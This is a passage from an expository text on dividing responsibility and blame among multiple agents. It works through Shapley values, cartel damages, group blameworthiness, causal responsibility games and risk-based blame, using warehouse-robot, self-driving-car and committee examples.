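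The answer for one incident depends on how a rule would treat other, imaginary incidents, but Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that very few of these are needed. It is enough to apply the conditions to the case at hand, to the same case with some of the players left out, and to sums and differences of these. Here, leaving out C gives the first piece in the table, leaving out B gives the second, and subtracting both from the full case gives the third.

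A related difficulty is that additivity rarely applies when harm is all or nothing, because the sum of two such penalties usually isn't all or nothing. The same problem arises in voting, where a coalition either wins or loses. Dubey solved it in 1975 with the transfer condition, which Abe describes. It requires the shares for "*v* or *w*" plus the shares for "*v* and *w*" to equal the shares for *v* plus the shares for *w*. The calculation in the table already has this form, since the corridor is blocked when "A and B" or "A and C" are inside, and both pairs are inside only when all three agents are.

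### Young's alternative

In 1985 Peyton Young replaced additivity and the null-player condition with a monotonicity condition, which requires that a robot's share not fall if its additions to every coalition rise or stay the same. (This differs from performance monotonicity, which concerns a robot's switch to a better policy.) The condition implies that a robot must get the same share under two harm functions if its additions are the same in both. This implication, called marginality, is weaker than monotonicity, but the Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies it together with efficiency and symmetry.

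Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves this by changing the harm function step by step. Each step keeps one player's additions fixed and makes the players more alike, until all of them are interchangeable. The wide-shelf case needs only one step. A adds 0 to an empty corridor and 6 to any other coalition. A's additions would also be 0 and 6 in a hypothetical corridor where any two robots cause a harm of 6 and all three cause 12. The three robots are interchangeable there, so each must get 4. By marginality, A also gets 4 in the wide-shelf case, which leaves 2 for B and C to share equally.

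Young's axioms are easier to defend than Shapley's as a theory of blame. Additivity is a condition on how shares are added up, whereas marginality is a recognisable idea about responsibility, namely that a robot's share should depend only on the difference it makes. Napel and Welter apply it to firms in the same way. Marginality also excludes the rule that divided the two-corridor penalty equally. A adds the same harm to every coalition whether or not C is blocking another corridor, so C's action can't raise A's share from 3 to 4.

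### The same shares from removable harm

The calculation so far has used the harm function *v*, but an operator who starts from what happened may prefer the removable harm *D*, which game theorists call the dual of *v*. For a single robot, *v* and *D* can differ completely, as they do for A in the wide-shelf case.

The Shapley values of *v* and *D* are nevertheless equal. When *i* joins the robots in *S* that have already changed, the removable harm grows by

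*D*(*S* with *i*) − *D*(*S*) = *v*(*N* without *S*) − *v*(*N* without *S* and *i*).

The right-hand side is what *i* adds to *v* when it joins all the robots outside *S*. Those robots come after *i* in the order, so what *i* adds to *D* in one order equals what it adds to *v* in the reverse order. For example, if A changes first, then B, then C, A removes 6 and the others remove nothing. In the reverse order (C, B, A), A adds 6 to *v* and the others add nothing. Since the reverse of every order is also in the list of orders, the two averages are equal.

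| Wide-shelf case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done alone, *v*({*i*}) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm removable alone, *D*({*i*}) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value from *v* or from *D* | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Abe calls this property self-duality. In voting, it means a party's power is the same whether we measure it by the proposals it can help pass or by those it can help block. Not every rule has this property. Abe gives a three-player counterexample, a rule that divides equally in one game, which is the same as our wide-shelf case, and follows the Shapley value in all others. Under this rule, A's share in the wide-shelf case would be 2 if the operator worked from *v* and 4 if the operator worked from *D*.

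The equality depends on fixed defaults. If the robots that change can pick a different default depending on which others are changing, *D*(*S*) may no longer equal *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *S*), and the argument by reversed orders fails.

### Cartel damages: a bill that somebody has to pay

Competition law gives the clearest reason why shares of blame should add up to the total harm. When firms form a cartel to fix prices, their customers pay too much. Under a 2014 European Union directive, a customer may sue any member of the cartel for all of its damages, even a member it never bought from. The other members must then contribute to what that firm paid according to "their relative responsibility for the harm caused", but the directive doesn't specify how to calculate it. Each firm is liable for the full amount, but the customer can collect it only once, so the firms' shares should add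 up to that amount.

Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages*, an earlier and longer version of their paper, work through an example. Firms 1 and 2 sell close substitutes, and firm 3 sells something less similar. A customer bought ten units from firm 1 and paid 375 too much. Here *v*(*S*) is the overcharge that would have resulted if only the firms in *S* had colluded and the others had competed. A model of the market supplies the figures:

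| Firms that collude | Overcharge on ten units |
|---|---|
| One firm or none | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 282 |
| 1 and 3 | 16.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 7.3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 375 |

The Shapley values are 172, 168 and 35. The marginal contributions are 368, 358 and 93, which add up to 819. Suppose the customer sued firm 2 and the other firms reimbursed it by marginal contribution. Firm 2 would receive 461 after paying 375, a profit of 86. In a cartel where any two of the three firms could have kept the price up, every marginal contribution would be 0, and whichever firm the customer sued would bear the whole cost. Efficiency needs no further defence here, because one firm has already paid the amount to be divided.

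Napel and Welter object to dividing damages by sales because sales don't show who caused the overcharge, although those shares would also add up to the total. The price of firm 1's product rose mainly because firms 1 and 2 stopped competing, so firm 3's Shapley share of this customer's damages is 9.3%, even though it made 47% of the cartel's sales. In the later paper, Napel and Welter simulated markets with four firms and compared six shortcuts, including equal division and shares of sales, revenue and profit. Which shortcut came closest to the Shapley value depended on how the firms differed.

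A small party can also have more power than its size suggests. Serrano describes a parliament with two parties of 48 seats and four parties of one seat each, where 51 votes make a majority. Each one-seat party has a Shapley value of 0.1, ten times its share of the seats, because the large parties need its vote.

The weak point of the cartel argument is that nobody observes the price a smaller cartel would have charged. Napel and Welter quote a practitioner who thinks the necessary data are almost never available. They answer that rough estimates are still very useful, since just sorting the smaller cartels into those that could keep prices up and those that couldn't gives surprisingly good shares. By contrast, a warehouse operator with a simulator can compute *v*(*S*) for coalitions that never occurred.

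### Bad luck, and agents that knew more

The case for efficiency is less obvious when robots block a corridor, because no robot pays anyone. One objection is that part of the harm may be bad luck. Suppose a fallen pallet already causes the workers 2 units of harm, and A and B bring the total to 6 by blocking the corridor. Then *v* is 2 even for the empty coalition. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that subtracting this amount from every *v*(*S*) leaves each player's marginal contributions unchanged. The shares then add up to 4, with 2 each for A and B, so efficiency doesn't require blaming the robots for the harm the pallet caused.

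Luck is harder to subtract when the harm depends on both luck and the robots' actions. Suppose A and B block the corridor every day, but a worker needs it only one day in ten. On that day each robot gets 3, and on the other nine each gets 0, although they behave the same way every day. An operator who thinks that blame should follow behaviour can instead set *v*(*N*) to the expected harm, 0.6, which gives each robot 0.3 every day. By additivity, the two methods give the same average blame in the long run. Compensation should be based on the actual harm, but the expected harm makes more sense for a planning objective, which is already an expectation.

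Efficiency also divides the whole harm among the listed parties, whoever they are. If the designer who left the corridor out of the robots' models counts as a third party, and the blockage would not have happened without that omission, the pair case becomes a unanimity game with three players and each gets 2. The null-player condition gives nothing to a listed party that contributed nothing, but none of the conditions corrects for leaving out a party that did contribute. Napel and Welter leave out firms that stayed outside the cartel, even though those firms' prices affect the damage, because only the infringers owe compensation. That is a legal decision about whom to hold to account, and an operator has to make a similar decision before calculating anything. An operator could also divide a measure of the group's blameworthiness instead of the harm.

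Symmetry is harder to justify when two agents have the same effect but different knowledge. Suppose A's map marked the corridor as a route for workers and B's didn't. The harm function is the same as before, so each still gets 3, but many people would blame A more. Napel and Welter adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of responsibility, in which a person is responsible for harm if they were at fault, their faulty act caused the harm, and the faulty aspect of the act was relevant to its causing the harm. The Shapley value measures only each party's causal contribution. In a cartel case, the court has already found every firm at fault, so equal effects are a reasonable basis for equal payments, but there is no comparable finding for the robots in the pair case.

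For ringleaders, Napel and Welter suggest weighted Shapley values, which divide each unanimity game in proportion to fixed weights instead of equally. If A's weight is twice B's, the pair case gives A 4 and B 2. The shares still add up to the total, but the harm function doesn't determine the weights, so the factor of two needs a separate justification. It may be simpler to keep the unweighted shares and deal with knowledge separately. Napel and Welter observe that criminal penalties follow different principles from compensation and take account of factors such as repeat offences and obstruction. Two firms can therefore owe equal compensation but deserve different fines.

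The null-player condition has a similar limit. A robot that speeds through an empty loading bay adds no harm to any coalition and gets no blame, however careless its policy. This is the right result for dividing the harm that occurred, but an operator who used the shares to find dangerous policies would miss this one.

The Shapley value makes A's blame depend on coalitions that never formed. Napel and Welter defend this for cartels by arguing that if one firm had refused to join, the others might have colluded anyway or might have stayed legal too, so every smaller cartel is relevant. They concede that these possibilities need not be equally likely, and that giving all orders equal chances treats the firms as alike in their moral choice to obey the law. Their argument is weaker for robots that plan separately. In the spare-robot case, if A had taken the other aisle, B and C would have followed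 the same policies and blocked the corridor without it. A's share of 2 therefore rests on the fairness conditions rather than on a prediction of what the other robots would have done.

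## What a group of agents is assumed to have done instead

The fairness conditions determine the shares only once someone has specified *v* or *D*. Both functions describe events that did not happen, so specifying either one means assuming what the robots would have done instead. That assumption can change the shares more than the choice of division rule can.

In the wide-shelf case, each robot's default has so far been to take another aisle. Suppose the other aisles are too narrow for A's shelf. An operator who assumes the delivery has to be made may then say that A had only one route, so its default is the corridor it actually used. B and C can still take another aisle.

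| Coalition *S* | *v*(*S*) if A's default is another aisle | *v*(*S*) if A's default is the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 |
| A, B | 6 | 6 |
| A, C | 6 | 6 |
| B, C | 0 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values of A, B, C | 4, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 3 |

Under the second default, A behaves the same way whether or not it belongs to the coalition, so it is a null player and its share falls from 4 to 0. The robots did the same things in both columns, and both divisions meet all four conditions, but A has the most blame under the first default and none under the second.

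Both defaults are reasonable, but they suit different decisions. The first column would be the same if A's default were to stay at the loading dock, so it suits an operator deciding whether to move the wide shelf that day. The second column suits an operator choosing routes for deliveries that have to be made.

There are more assumptions to make for a group than for a single agent. If two of three robots had left the corridor, the third might have carried on, followed them or got in their way. It's also unclear whether two robots that plan separately could have arranged to leave together.

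### The cost of acting together

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a measure of a single agent's blame in 2018. It is based on how much the agent could have lowered the probability of the harm by acting differently, discounted by how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to do so. Someone who could have prevented an accident only by giving up their life gets little or no blame.

This measure gives an odd result for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) illustrates it with 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, the whole stock dies. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish and concludes that the fish will die whatever he does, so they all overfish and the stock dies.

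No fisherman could have changed the probability of the fish dying out by more than a tiny amount, so each one's blame is close to 0. Their beliefs were not unreasonable either, since their predictions came true. This is the spare-robot case on a larger scale, because all 100 overfished and 91 would have had to stop for the fish to survive.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the blame of groups first. For a group *S*, they compare what it did with everything it could have brought about by coordinating:

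blame(*S*) = the largest value, over the possible alternatives, of [*p*₁ − *p*₂] × [*K* − (*c*₂ − *c*₁)] / *K*.

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the harm given what the group did, and *p*₂ is the probability under the alternative. The costs to the group are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *K* is a constant that sets how heavily cost counts. If either difference is negative, the formula replaces it with 0.

The cost of the alternative includes the effort of arranging it. If no two fishermen speak the same language, *c*₂ − *c*₁ is close to *K* and the group has almost no blame. The group is quite blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing. Friedenberg and Halpern assign a cost directly to each result that coordination could have had, and the user of the formula has to supply these costs. They don't model how the fishermen would lobby politicians or install sensors, because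 a full model of this may be impossible to write.

In the spare-robot case, suppose *K* is 100 and any two robots could have arranged a joint detour at an extra cost of 20. If a pair had done so, the corridor would certainly have been open, so each pair has blame 1 × 80/100 = 0.8. The three together also have 0.8, because a group can do anything some of its members can do. A single robot has 0. Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame by the Shapley value, which gives each robot 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

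Suppose that C has a faulty radio, so that any arrangement with C costs 80. A and B as a pair still have a blame of 0.8, but each pair that includes C has a blame of 0.2. The Shapley values become about 0.37 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.07 for C, although C stood in the corridor like the others. That may be fair to C, which was hard to reach. But if the shares count against the robots' owners, an owner could lower a robot's blame by giving it a worse radio.

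The method still gives each fisherman only a little blame, but the individual shares now add up to the blame of the group. If the fishermen are interchangeable, symmetry and efficiency give each of them a hundredth of the group's blame, which is at most 0.01.

A second example shows how strongly the result depends on beliefs. A seven-member committee votes on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Everyone agrees that the bill should pass, but five members vote no for reasons of their own, and it fails. Member 1 believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that *n* members could raise everybody's chance by 5*n* percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would cost a further 2,000. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

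| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blame | Member's own blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds 3*n* points instead of 5*n* | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | Others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 6 voted for the bill but still gets some blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. In member 3's case, the group's blame is lower than in the first row, but her own is higher because her vote matters more when pressure works less well.

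Each row uses one member's beliefs, so the values in the last column are not shares of a single total. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use, and suggest either the agent's own or those that society thinks a reasonable agent should hold. Using the agent's own beliefs fails for side effects. The robots' models leave out the blocked corridor, so under those models no action would have made it less likely, and every group of robots would get a blame of 0. The probabilities therefore have to come from the monitor or the designer.

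Some philosophers reject dividing blame at all. D. E. Cooper argued in 1968 that a group can be responsible without its members having particular shares, and compared it to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients. Friedenberg and Halpern think he would reject efficiency. The comparison fits the pair case well, since neither robot does any harm alone. But a Shapley value of 3 means only that the fairness conditions assign half the blockage to A, not that A produced half of it. That is worth reporting if somebody needs individual numbers, as a court does when one firm has paid on behalf of the whole cartel.

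### Two stones and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. Under the simplest test of causation, a throw caused the breakage only if the bottle would not have broken without it. Neither throw meets this test, because if either child had not thrown, the other's stone would still have broken the bottle.

Halpern and Pearl's well-known account of actual causes avoids this result by letting us hold some facts fixed while we change others. Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The same reasoning does not make Billy's throw a cause.

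Baier, Funke and Majumdar, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object that nobody decided Billy's stone should miss, since the miss followed from the two throws and the laws of physics. They replace the children with two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Even if one bullet arrives first, we would hold both responsible.

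In their own account, only the players' strategies can change. A strategy is a plan for every situation in which the player might have to act. A coalition is causally responsible if it could have avoided the outcome with a different joint strategy while everybody else kept theirs, and if no smaller part of the coalition could have done so. A coalition has the value 1 if it contains a responsible coalition and 0 if it doesn't, and each player's share of responsibility is their Shapley value. Suzy and Billy could have saved the bottle only together, so each gets 1/2.

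Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Halpern and Pearl define causes. Halpern's later work with Friedenberg on blame compares only the probabilities and costs of alternatives, so the order in which the stones arrive doesn't matter there either. Suppose two robots, A and B, each carry a shelf wide enough to block the corridor on its own, and A gets there first. A description of what blocked the workers would mention A's shelf. But the corridor opens only if both robots leave, so equal shares of blame are more informative for an operator who wants it open.

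A strategy, unlike a list of actions, includes how each player would have reacted to the others. If Billy would have thrown only after seeing Suzy throw, then Suzy could have saved the bottle on her own by not throwing, so she gets all the responsibility.

Baier and colleagues show the effect with a car accident that leaves three people in need of first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim. The first helps, the others do not, and at least one victim dies. If bystanders 2, 3 and 4 would each have refused to help whatever the others did, each gets 1/3 of the blame. But if bystander 4 would have followed bystander 3's example, the shares of 2, 3 and 4 become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

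These are the same shares as in the spare-robot and wide-shelf cases. With fixed refusals, any two of the three could have saved the remaining victims. If 4 would have copied 3, then 3 could have saved them alone, or 2 and 4 could have saved them together. Likewise, if C would have followed A out in the spare-robot case, A could have cleared the corridor alone, and the shares would be 4, 1 and 1 instead of 2 each. The operator needs the robots' policies to find out whether C would have followed, because the record of where the robots drove is the same either way.

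Baier and colleagues also define a stricter notion. A coalition is strategically responsible if, at some point in the events, it could have guaranteed a different outcome given what its members knew. Suppose ten marksmen form a firing squad and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility. Only the ten together could have been sure of sparing the prisoner, so each has 1/10 of the strategic responsibility.

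In a variant of the accident, bystanders 1 and 3 help and 2 and 4 don't. Bystander 4 arrives last, sees one victim still without help, and knows that nobody else is coming. Bystander 2 couldn't be certain of that, so all the strategic responsibility goes to bystander 4.

This is one answer to the earlier objection about robots with different maps. The operator can keep the same division rule and give value only to coalitions that knew how to avoid the harm. Doing so requires a detailed model of which agents could tell which situations apart. Checking one coalition takes polynomial time (the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game), but the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

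### Hostile and helpful outsiders

Suppose a robot had taken a turn before the corridor and reached a part of the warehouse where nobody drove that day. No record shows what would have happened there. A method from software verification deals with this by making an explicit assumption about every decision the system never faced.

Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, study systems described by a set of states and the possible moves between them. They divide responsibility among the states, which act as the players, so the result identifies decision points in a program and not robots. The calculation starts from a recorded run that ended in failure and takes a coalition *C* of states:

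1. Each state on the run that is outside *C* has to repeat the move it made.
2. Each state in *C* may make any move available to it.
3. States outside *C* that the run never visited choose freely. Under the optimistic assumption they try to avoid the failure, and under the pessimistic assumption they try to bring it about.

The value of *C* is 1 if *C* can then make sure the failure does not occur, and 0 otherwise. Each state's responsibility is its Shapley value under this function.

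For example, a robot reaches a fork and takes the corridor, which leads to a blockage. It could have taken a side aisle to a second fork, where one branch leads to the loading dock and the other back into the corridor. If the robot would have taken the branch to the loading dock, changing its choice at the first fork is enough to avoid the blockage. Otherwise, its choices at both forks have to change.

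| Decision point | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| First fork | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second fork, never reached | 0 | 1/2 |

The pessimistic column assigns half the responsibility to a decision that the robot never made. That would be a strange description of the incident, but it is useful to a programmer. If nobody has tested the second fork, repairing the first may only delay the blockage. If the code at the second fork is known to work, the optimistic column is better. Under the optimistic assumption, only states on the recorded run can have responsibility.

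The assumption also changes the amount of computation. The simplest failures consist of entering a forbidden state, or of never reaching a goal. For both, Baier and colleagues give these results:

| Task | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a state has any responsibility | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Compute a state's responsibility | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems whose running time doesn't grow exponentially in the worst case. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of determining whether one exists, and are at least as hard.

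Under the optimistic assumption, if a coalition of states can avoid a final failure such as a crash, one of its states can do so without help from the others on the run. This is the last state on the recorded run that the changed system still reaches. It must be in the coalition and must leave the run there, since otherwise the system would continue along the run. If its detour leads back to an earlier point, the system follows the recorded run to the same state and leaves the run again. It is therefore enough to consider single states. If *k* of them could each have avoided the crash, each gets 1/*k* of the blame, and a program can find them by testing one state at a time. Under the pessimistic assumption, a state may need partners in places the run never visited, as the first fork does here, so the program has to search through combinations.

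*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the helpful assumption to agents in games with random events. It starts from *v* instead of *D*. The coalition keeps the strategies it actually used. For each coalition, the agents outside it choose whatever makes the harm least likely, instead of following one fixed default.

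Their example has two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. They crash unless at least one of them stops. Car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 even if it brakes, and car 2 with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, so a crash is certain and *v* of both cars is 1. For car 1 alone, *v* is 0.6, because car 2 is assumed to brake and may still slide. For car 2 alone it is 0.2. For the empty coalition it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the risk that remains when both brake. Then

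car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64,

car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

Car 1 gets the larger share because its brakes work better, so it had more power to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because the cars could not have avoided the other 0.12. The fallen pallet's share of the harm was excluded earlier in the same way.

Mu and Najib then let the agents take their own responsibility into account. Each agent's objective is its expected reward minus λ times its responsibility, where λ is a weight. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies such that no agent can do better by changing its own alone. The same formula gives the responsibilities for every combination of choices:

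| Who brakes | Probability of a crash | Car 1's responsibility | Car 2's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Car 1 only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Car 2 only | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the delay from braking lowers each car's reward by 0.1, that the cars have no other rewards at stake, and that λ is 1. Braking lowers car 1's responsibility by 0.64 or 0.48, depending on what car 2 does, so car 1 gains by braking either way. Once car 1 brakes, braking would lower car 2's responsibility by only 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 it would lose from the delay. In equilibrium, car 1 brakes and car 2 drives on, with a 20% risk of a crash. If λ is 2, both cars brake and the risk falls to 12%.

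An agent's action can reduce its responsibility term by less than it reduces the probability of harm. For example, when car 2 doesn't brake, braking by car 1 lowers the probability of a crash by 0.8 but lowers car 1's responsibility by only 0.64.

Mu and Najib show that, for outcomes such as reaching or avoiding a given state, a program can compute equilibria using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the game. The running time may still grow exponentially, so the computation could be slow for a large fleet.

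One of their general claims is wrong. They state that if an avoidable outcome includes a narrower one, an agent's responsibility for the broader outcome is at least as large as for the narrower one. Take the narrower outcome "A and B are both in the corridor" and the broader one "B is in the corridor". When both robots enter, A's responsibility is 1/2 for the narrower outcome and 0 for the broader one, because A has no influence over where B goes. They assume that a player's Shapley value never falls when *v* rises for some coalitions and falls for none, but such a change can increase B's share and reduce A's. The error doesn't affect the definition, which gives the sensible answer in this example.

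### Following one action through other agents

The methods so far divide an outcome among all the agents that acted. An investigator may instead want to know how one suspicious action led to the outcome. If A had turned away before the corridor, C might have followed A, and part of the benefit would then have come through C.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies effects of this kind. Its main example is a sepsis treatment simulator in which a clinician and an AI assistant care for a patient together. In one simulated case, the treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

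That figure includes everything that would have followed from the change. The patient's condition would have been different, and the clinician and the AI would have made different decisions later. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6% of the effect to the later decisions and 54.4% to the direct influence on the patient's condition.

Switching on the two parts one at a time and adding the results can fail to separate them. In a version of the spare-robot case, A chooses its route first, C copies A, and B always uses the corridor.

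| A's route | C's route | Robots in the corridor | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| as it happened | as it happened | A, B, C | 6 |
| changed | as it would react | B | 0 |
| as it happened | as it would react | A, B | 6 |
| changed | as it happened | B, C | 6 |

The total effect of A's change is 0 − 6 = −6. C's reaction alone has an effect of 6 − 6 = 0, and so does A's own move alone, so the two separate effects do not add up to the total. This is overdetermination again, since the corridor opens only when both A and C are gone.

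Triangulating between the rows solves the arithmetic. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that

total effect = effect through the later agents − reverse effect through the state.

The reverse effect starts from the situation in which everything has changed and undoes only the direct influence on the state. Here, that puts A back in the corridor while C stays out, which raises the harm from 0 to 6. The formula correctly gives 0 − 6 = −6.

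However, the formula counts the whole joint effect as passing through the state. We could equally well start with A's move and then undo C's reaction, which also raises the harm from 0 to 6. The total would still be −6, but all of it would pass through C. The two calculations are like the two orders in which a pair of robots can arrive, and averaging them would give each part −3. The split in the sepsis case might also change if we calculated it in the other order, so the 45.6% figure may depend on the method used.

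Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide each part. For the part that passes through agents, they calculate what the effect would be if only some of the agents reacted, and take the Shapley value over these groups, so the clinician's and the AI's shares add up to the whole effect of their later decisions. For the part that passes through the patient's state, they give each time step a share in proportion to how much knowing the random events at that step would reduce uncertainty about the effect. If nothing is random, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so they leave this part undivided. They also tried the method in a grid world where a language model plans a sequence of tasks for two trained agents, a setup closer to a warehouse controlled by a central planner.

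The 82% figure depends on an assumption about randomness. Different causal models can match the same observed data but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case, because they differ in how the same chance events would have played out under other actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming a particular form of randomness, which they call noise monotonicity. Any decision process of the type they study can be written in this form, so observations alone can't disprove the assumption. An operator with a simulator can instead replay the same random events with one action changed, as in Moghaddasi's wildfire experiments, but the answer then depends on how well the simulator represents the warehouse.

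### Blame for harm that did not occur

In all these examples, something went wrong. But an act may be dangerous without causing harm, as when a car speeds through a junction that happens to be empty. Many legal systems punish dangerous acts of this kind, such as reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, point out that most formal accounts of responsibility require that the harm happened and that the agents could have prevented it for certain. The second requirement causes trouble when outcomes are random. In one of their examples, a medical adviser chooses among three treatments for a patient who has a 60% risk of dying without treatment. The risk is 55% with treatment A, 30% with B and 10% with C. If the adviser picks A and the patient dies, the adviser is not responsible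 under the usual definition, because no treatment was certain to save the patient.

Gladyshev and colleagues compare three definitions based on risk. Under the first, which comes from earlier work, agents are to blame if they let the risk exceed a fixed limit when they could have kept it below. They consider this definition too restrictive, since laws against endangerment usually don't specify a probability, and propose two that need no such number. Under one, agents are to blame if they fail to take the lowest risk available, and under the other, if they raise the risk above its starting level.

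A second example shows why one of these isn't enough. A self-driving car on a highway has an accident risk of 0.001% at its current speed. It can keep that speed, accelerate, or stop in a parking lot.

| Choice | Risk | Blame for not taking the lowest risk | Blame for raising the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 30% | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no | no |
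| Car keeps its speed | 0.001% | yes | no |
| Car accelerates | 0.005% | yes | yes |
| Car stops | 0 | no | no |

The lowest-risk rule works for the treatments, but it would blame a car for driving normally. The other rule works for the car but excuses the adviser who picked treatment A, because A is slightly better than no treatment. Gladyshev and colleagues do not choose between the rules. They regard their main contribution as the logic in which such definitions can be stated and checked by a program. Neither definition weighs the risk against what an agent must give up to avoid it, as Friedenberg and Halpern's formula does. If the lost journey counted against stopping, stopping would no longer be the car's only blameless choice.

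Judging by risk would assign blame to the robot that speeds through an empty loading bay. Like dividing the expected harm, it gives the same answer whether or not a worker needs the corridor. Mu and Najib's figures already have this property because they depend on the strategies, not on the outcome. If only car 1 brakes, car 2 has a responsibility of 0.08 even on the four days in five when there is no crash.

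However, the definitions of Gladyshev and colleagues pick out the smallest groups that knew how to lower the risk whatever the others did, without giving shares of the blame. If the robots in the spare-robot case had known about the corridor, each of the three pairs would meet the definition, but no single robot would.

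## The conflict between full division and good incentives

Ideally, the robots' shares of blame would add up to the whole harm, as Shapley values do, and a robot's share would fall when it helps the group, as its marginal contribution does. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proves that no scheme can do both if it also meets the symmetry and null-player conditions.

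### Blame as a shortfall

Their agents share one reward, and *J* is the expected discounted total of that reward under the agents' joint policy. The group's shortfall is *J* under the best possible joint policy minus *J* under the policies the agents actually follow. A scheme divides this shortfall into shares of blame, none of them negative. For each coalition *S*, they also define

*D*(*S*) = the best *J* that *S* can reach while all others keep their policies − the actual *J*.

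This is the removable harm, except that the members of *S* may replan together in whatever way is best for the group, instead of following a fixed default. Adding a member never reduces the harm a coalition can remove, because the new member can always keep its old policy. The shortfall excludes harm that no policy could have avoided. In the three corridor cases, a robot can do no better than take the other aisle, so if detours carry no penalty, *D*(*S*) and the Shapley values are the same as before.

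Triantafyllou and colleagues add several conditions to those from game theory. Validity is a weaker form of efficiency: the shares may add up to less than the shortfall but cannot exceed it. Rationality applies the same limit to every coalition, so the members of *S* together never get more blame than *D*(*S*), the harm they could have removed. The Shapley value violates rationality in the wide-shelf case, where B gets a blame of 1 although it could have removed no harm alone.

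Performance monotonicity, a condition on incentives, requires that an agent's blame not rise when the agent switches to a policy that is at least as good for the group, with all other agents' policies fixed. Marginal contribution satisfies this condition because of the same cancellation used in the incentive proof for difference rewards.

### Why no scheme meets all four conditions

The spare-robot case shows the conflict. Suppose that A leaves the corridor while B and C stay. A can then remove no harm, alone or with others, so its blame is 0 under the null-player condition. The harm is 6 whether A is in the corridor or not, so going back in is as good for the group as staying out. Under performance monotonicity, A's blame therefore can't rise when it goes back in, so its blame in the spare-robot case is also 0. The same argument gives 0 to B and C, which leaves the whole harm of 6 unassigned.

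The proof by Triantafyllou and colleagues avoids ties, so it is not open to the objection that the argument above treats them too strictly and that a scheme should be free to give A some credit for leaving. It uses a game with two agents and three actions each. If we multiply its figures by 3 and write them as penalties, the game becomes an extension of the pair case. Besides the corridor and the other aisle, each robot can drive through the packing area, which harms the workers by 3.3 whether one robot does so or both.

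| Joint penalty | B: corridor | B: other aisle | B: packing area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: corridor | 6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A: other aisle | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A: packing area | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The proof takes three steps:

1. Both robots start in the corridor. Either could remove the whole harm by taking the other aisle, so they are interchangeable. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets 3.
2. A switches to the packing area and the harm falls to 3.3. B's route no longer makes any difference, so B is a null player and gets 0. By efficiency, A gets all 3.3.
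3. A's switch has lowered the harm by 2.7 but raised A's blame from 3 to 3.3, which performance monotonicity forbids.

Any harm between 3 and 6 in the packing area would give the same contradiction.

A still has a perfect option in this example, since it gets no blame if it takes the other aisle, so the conflict may look harmless. It isn't once we shut the other aisle to A and leave it open to B. With B in the corridor, the best A can do is drive through the packing area:

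| A's route | Harm | A's marginal contribution | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| Packing area | 3.3 | 0 | 1.65 |

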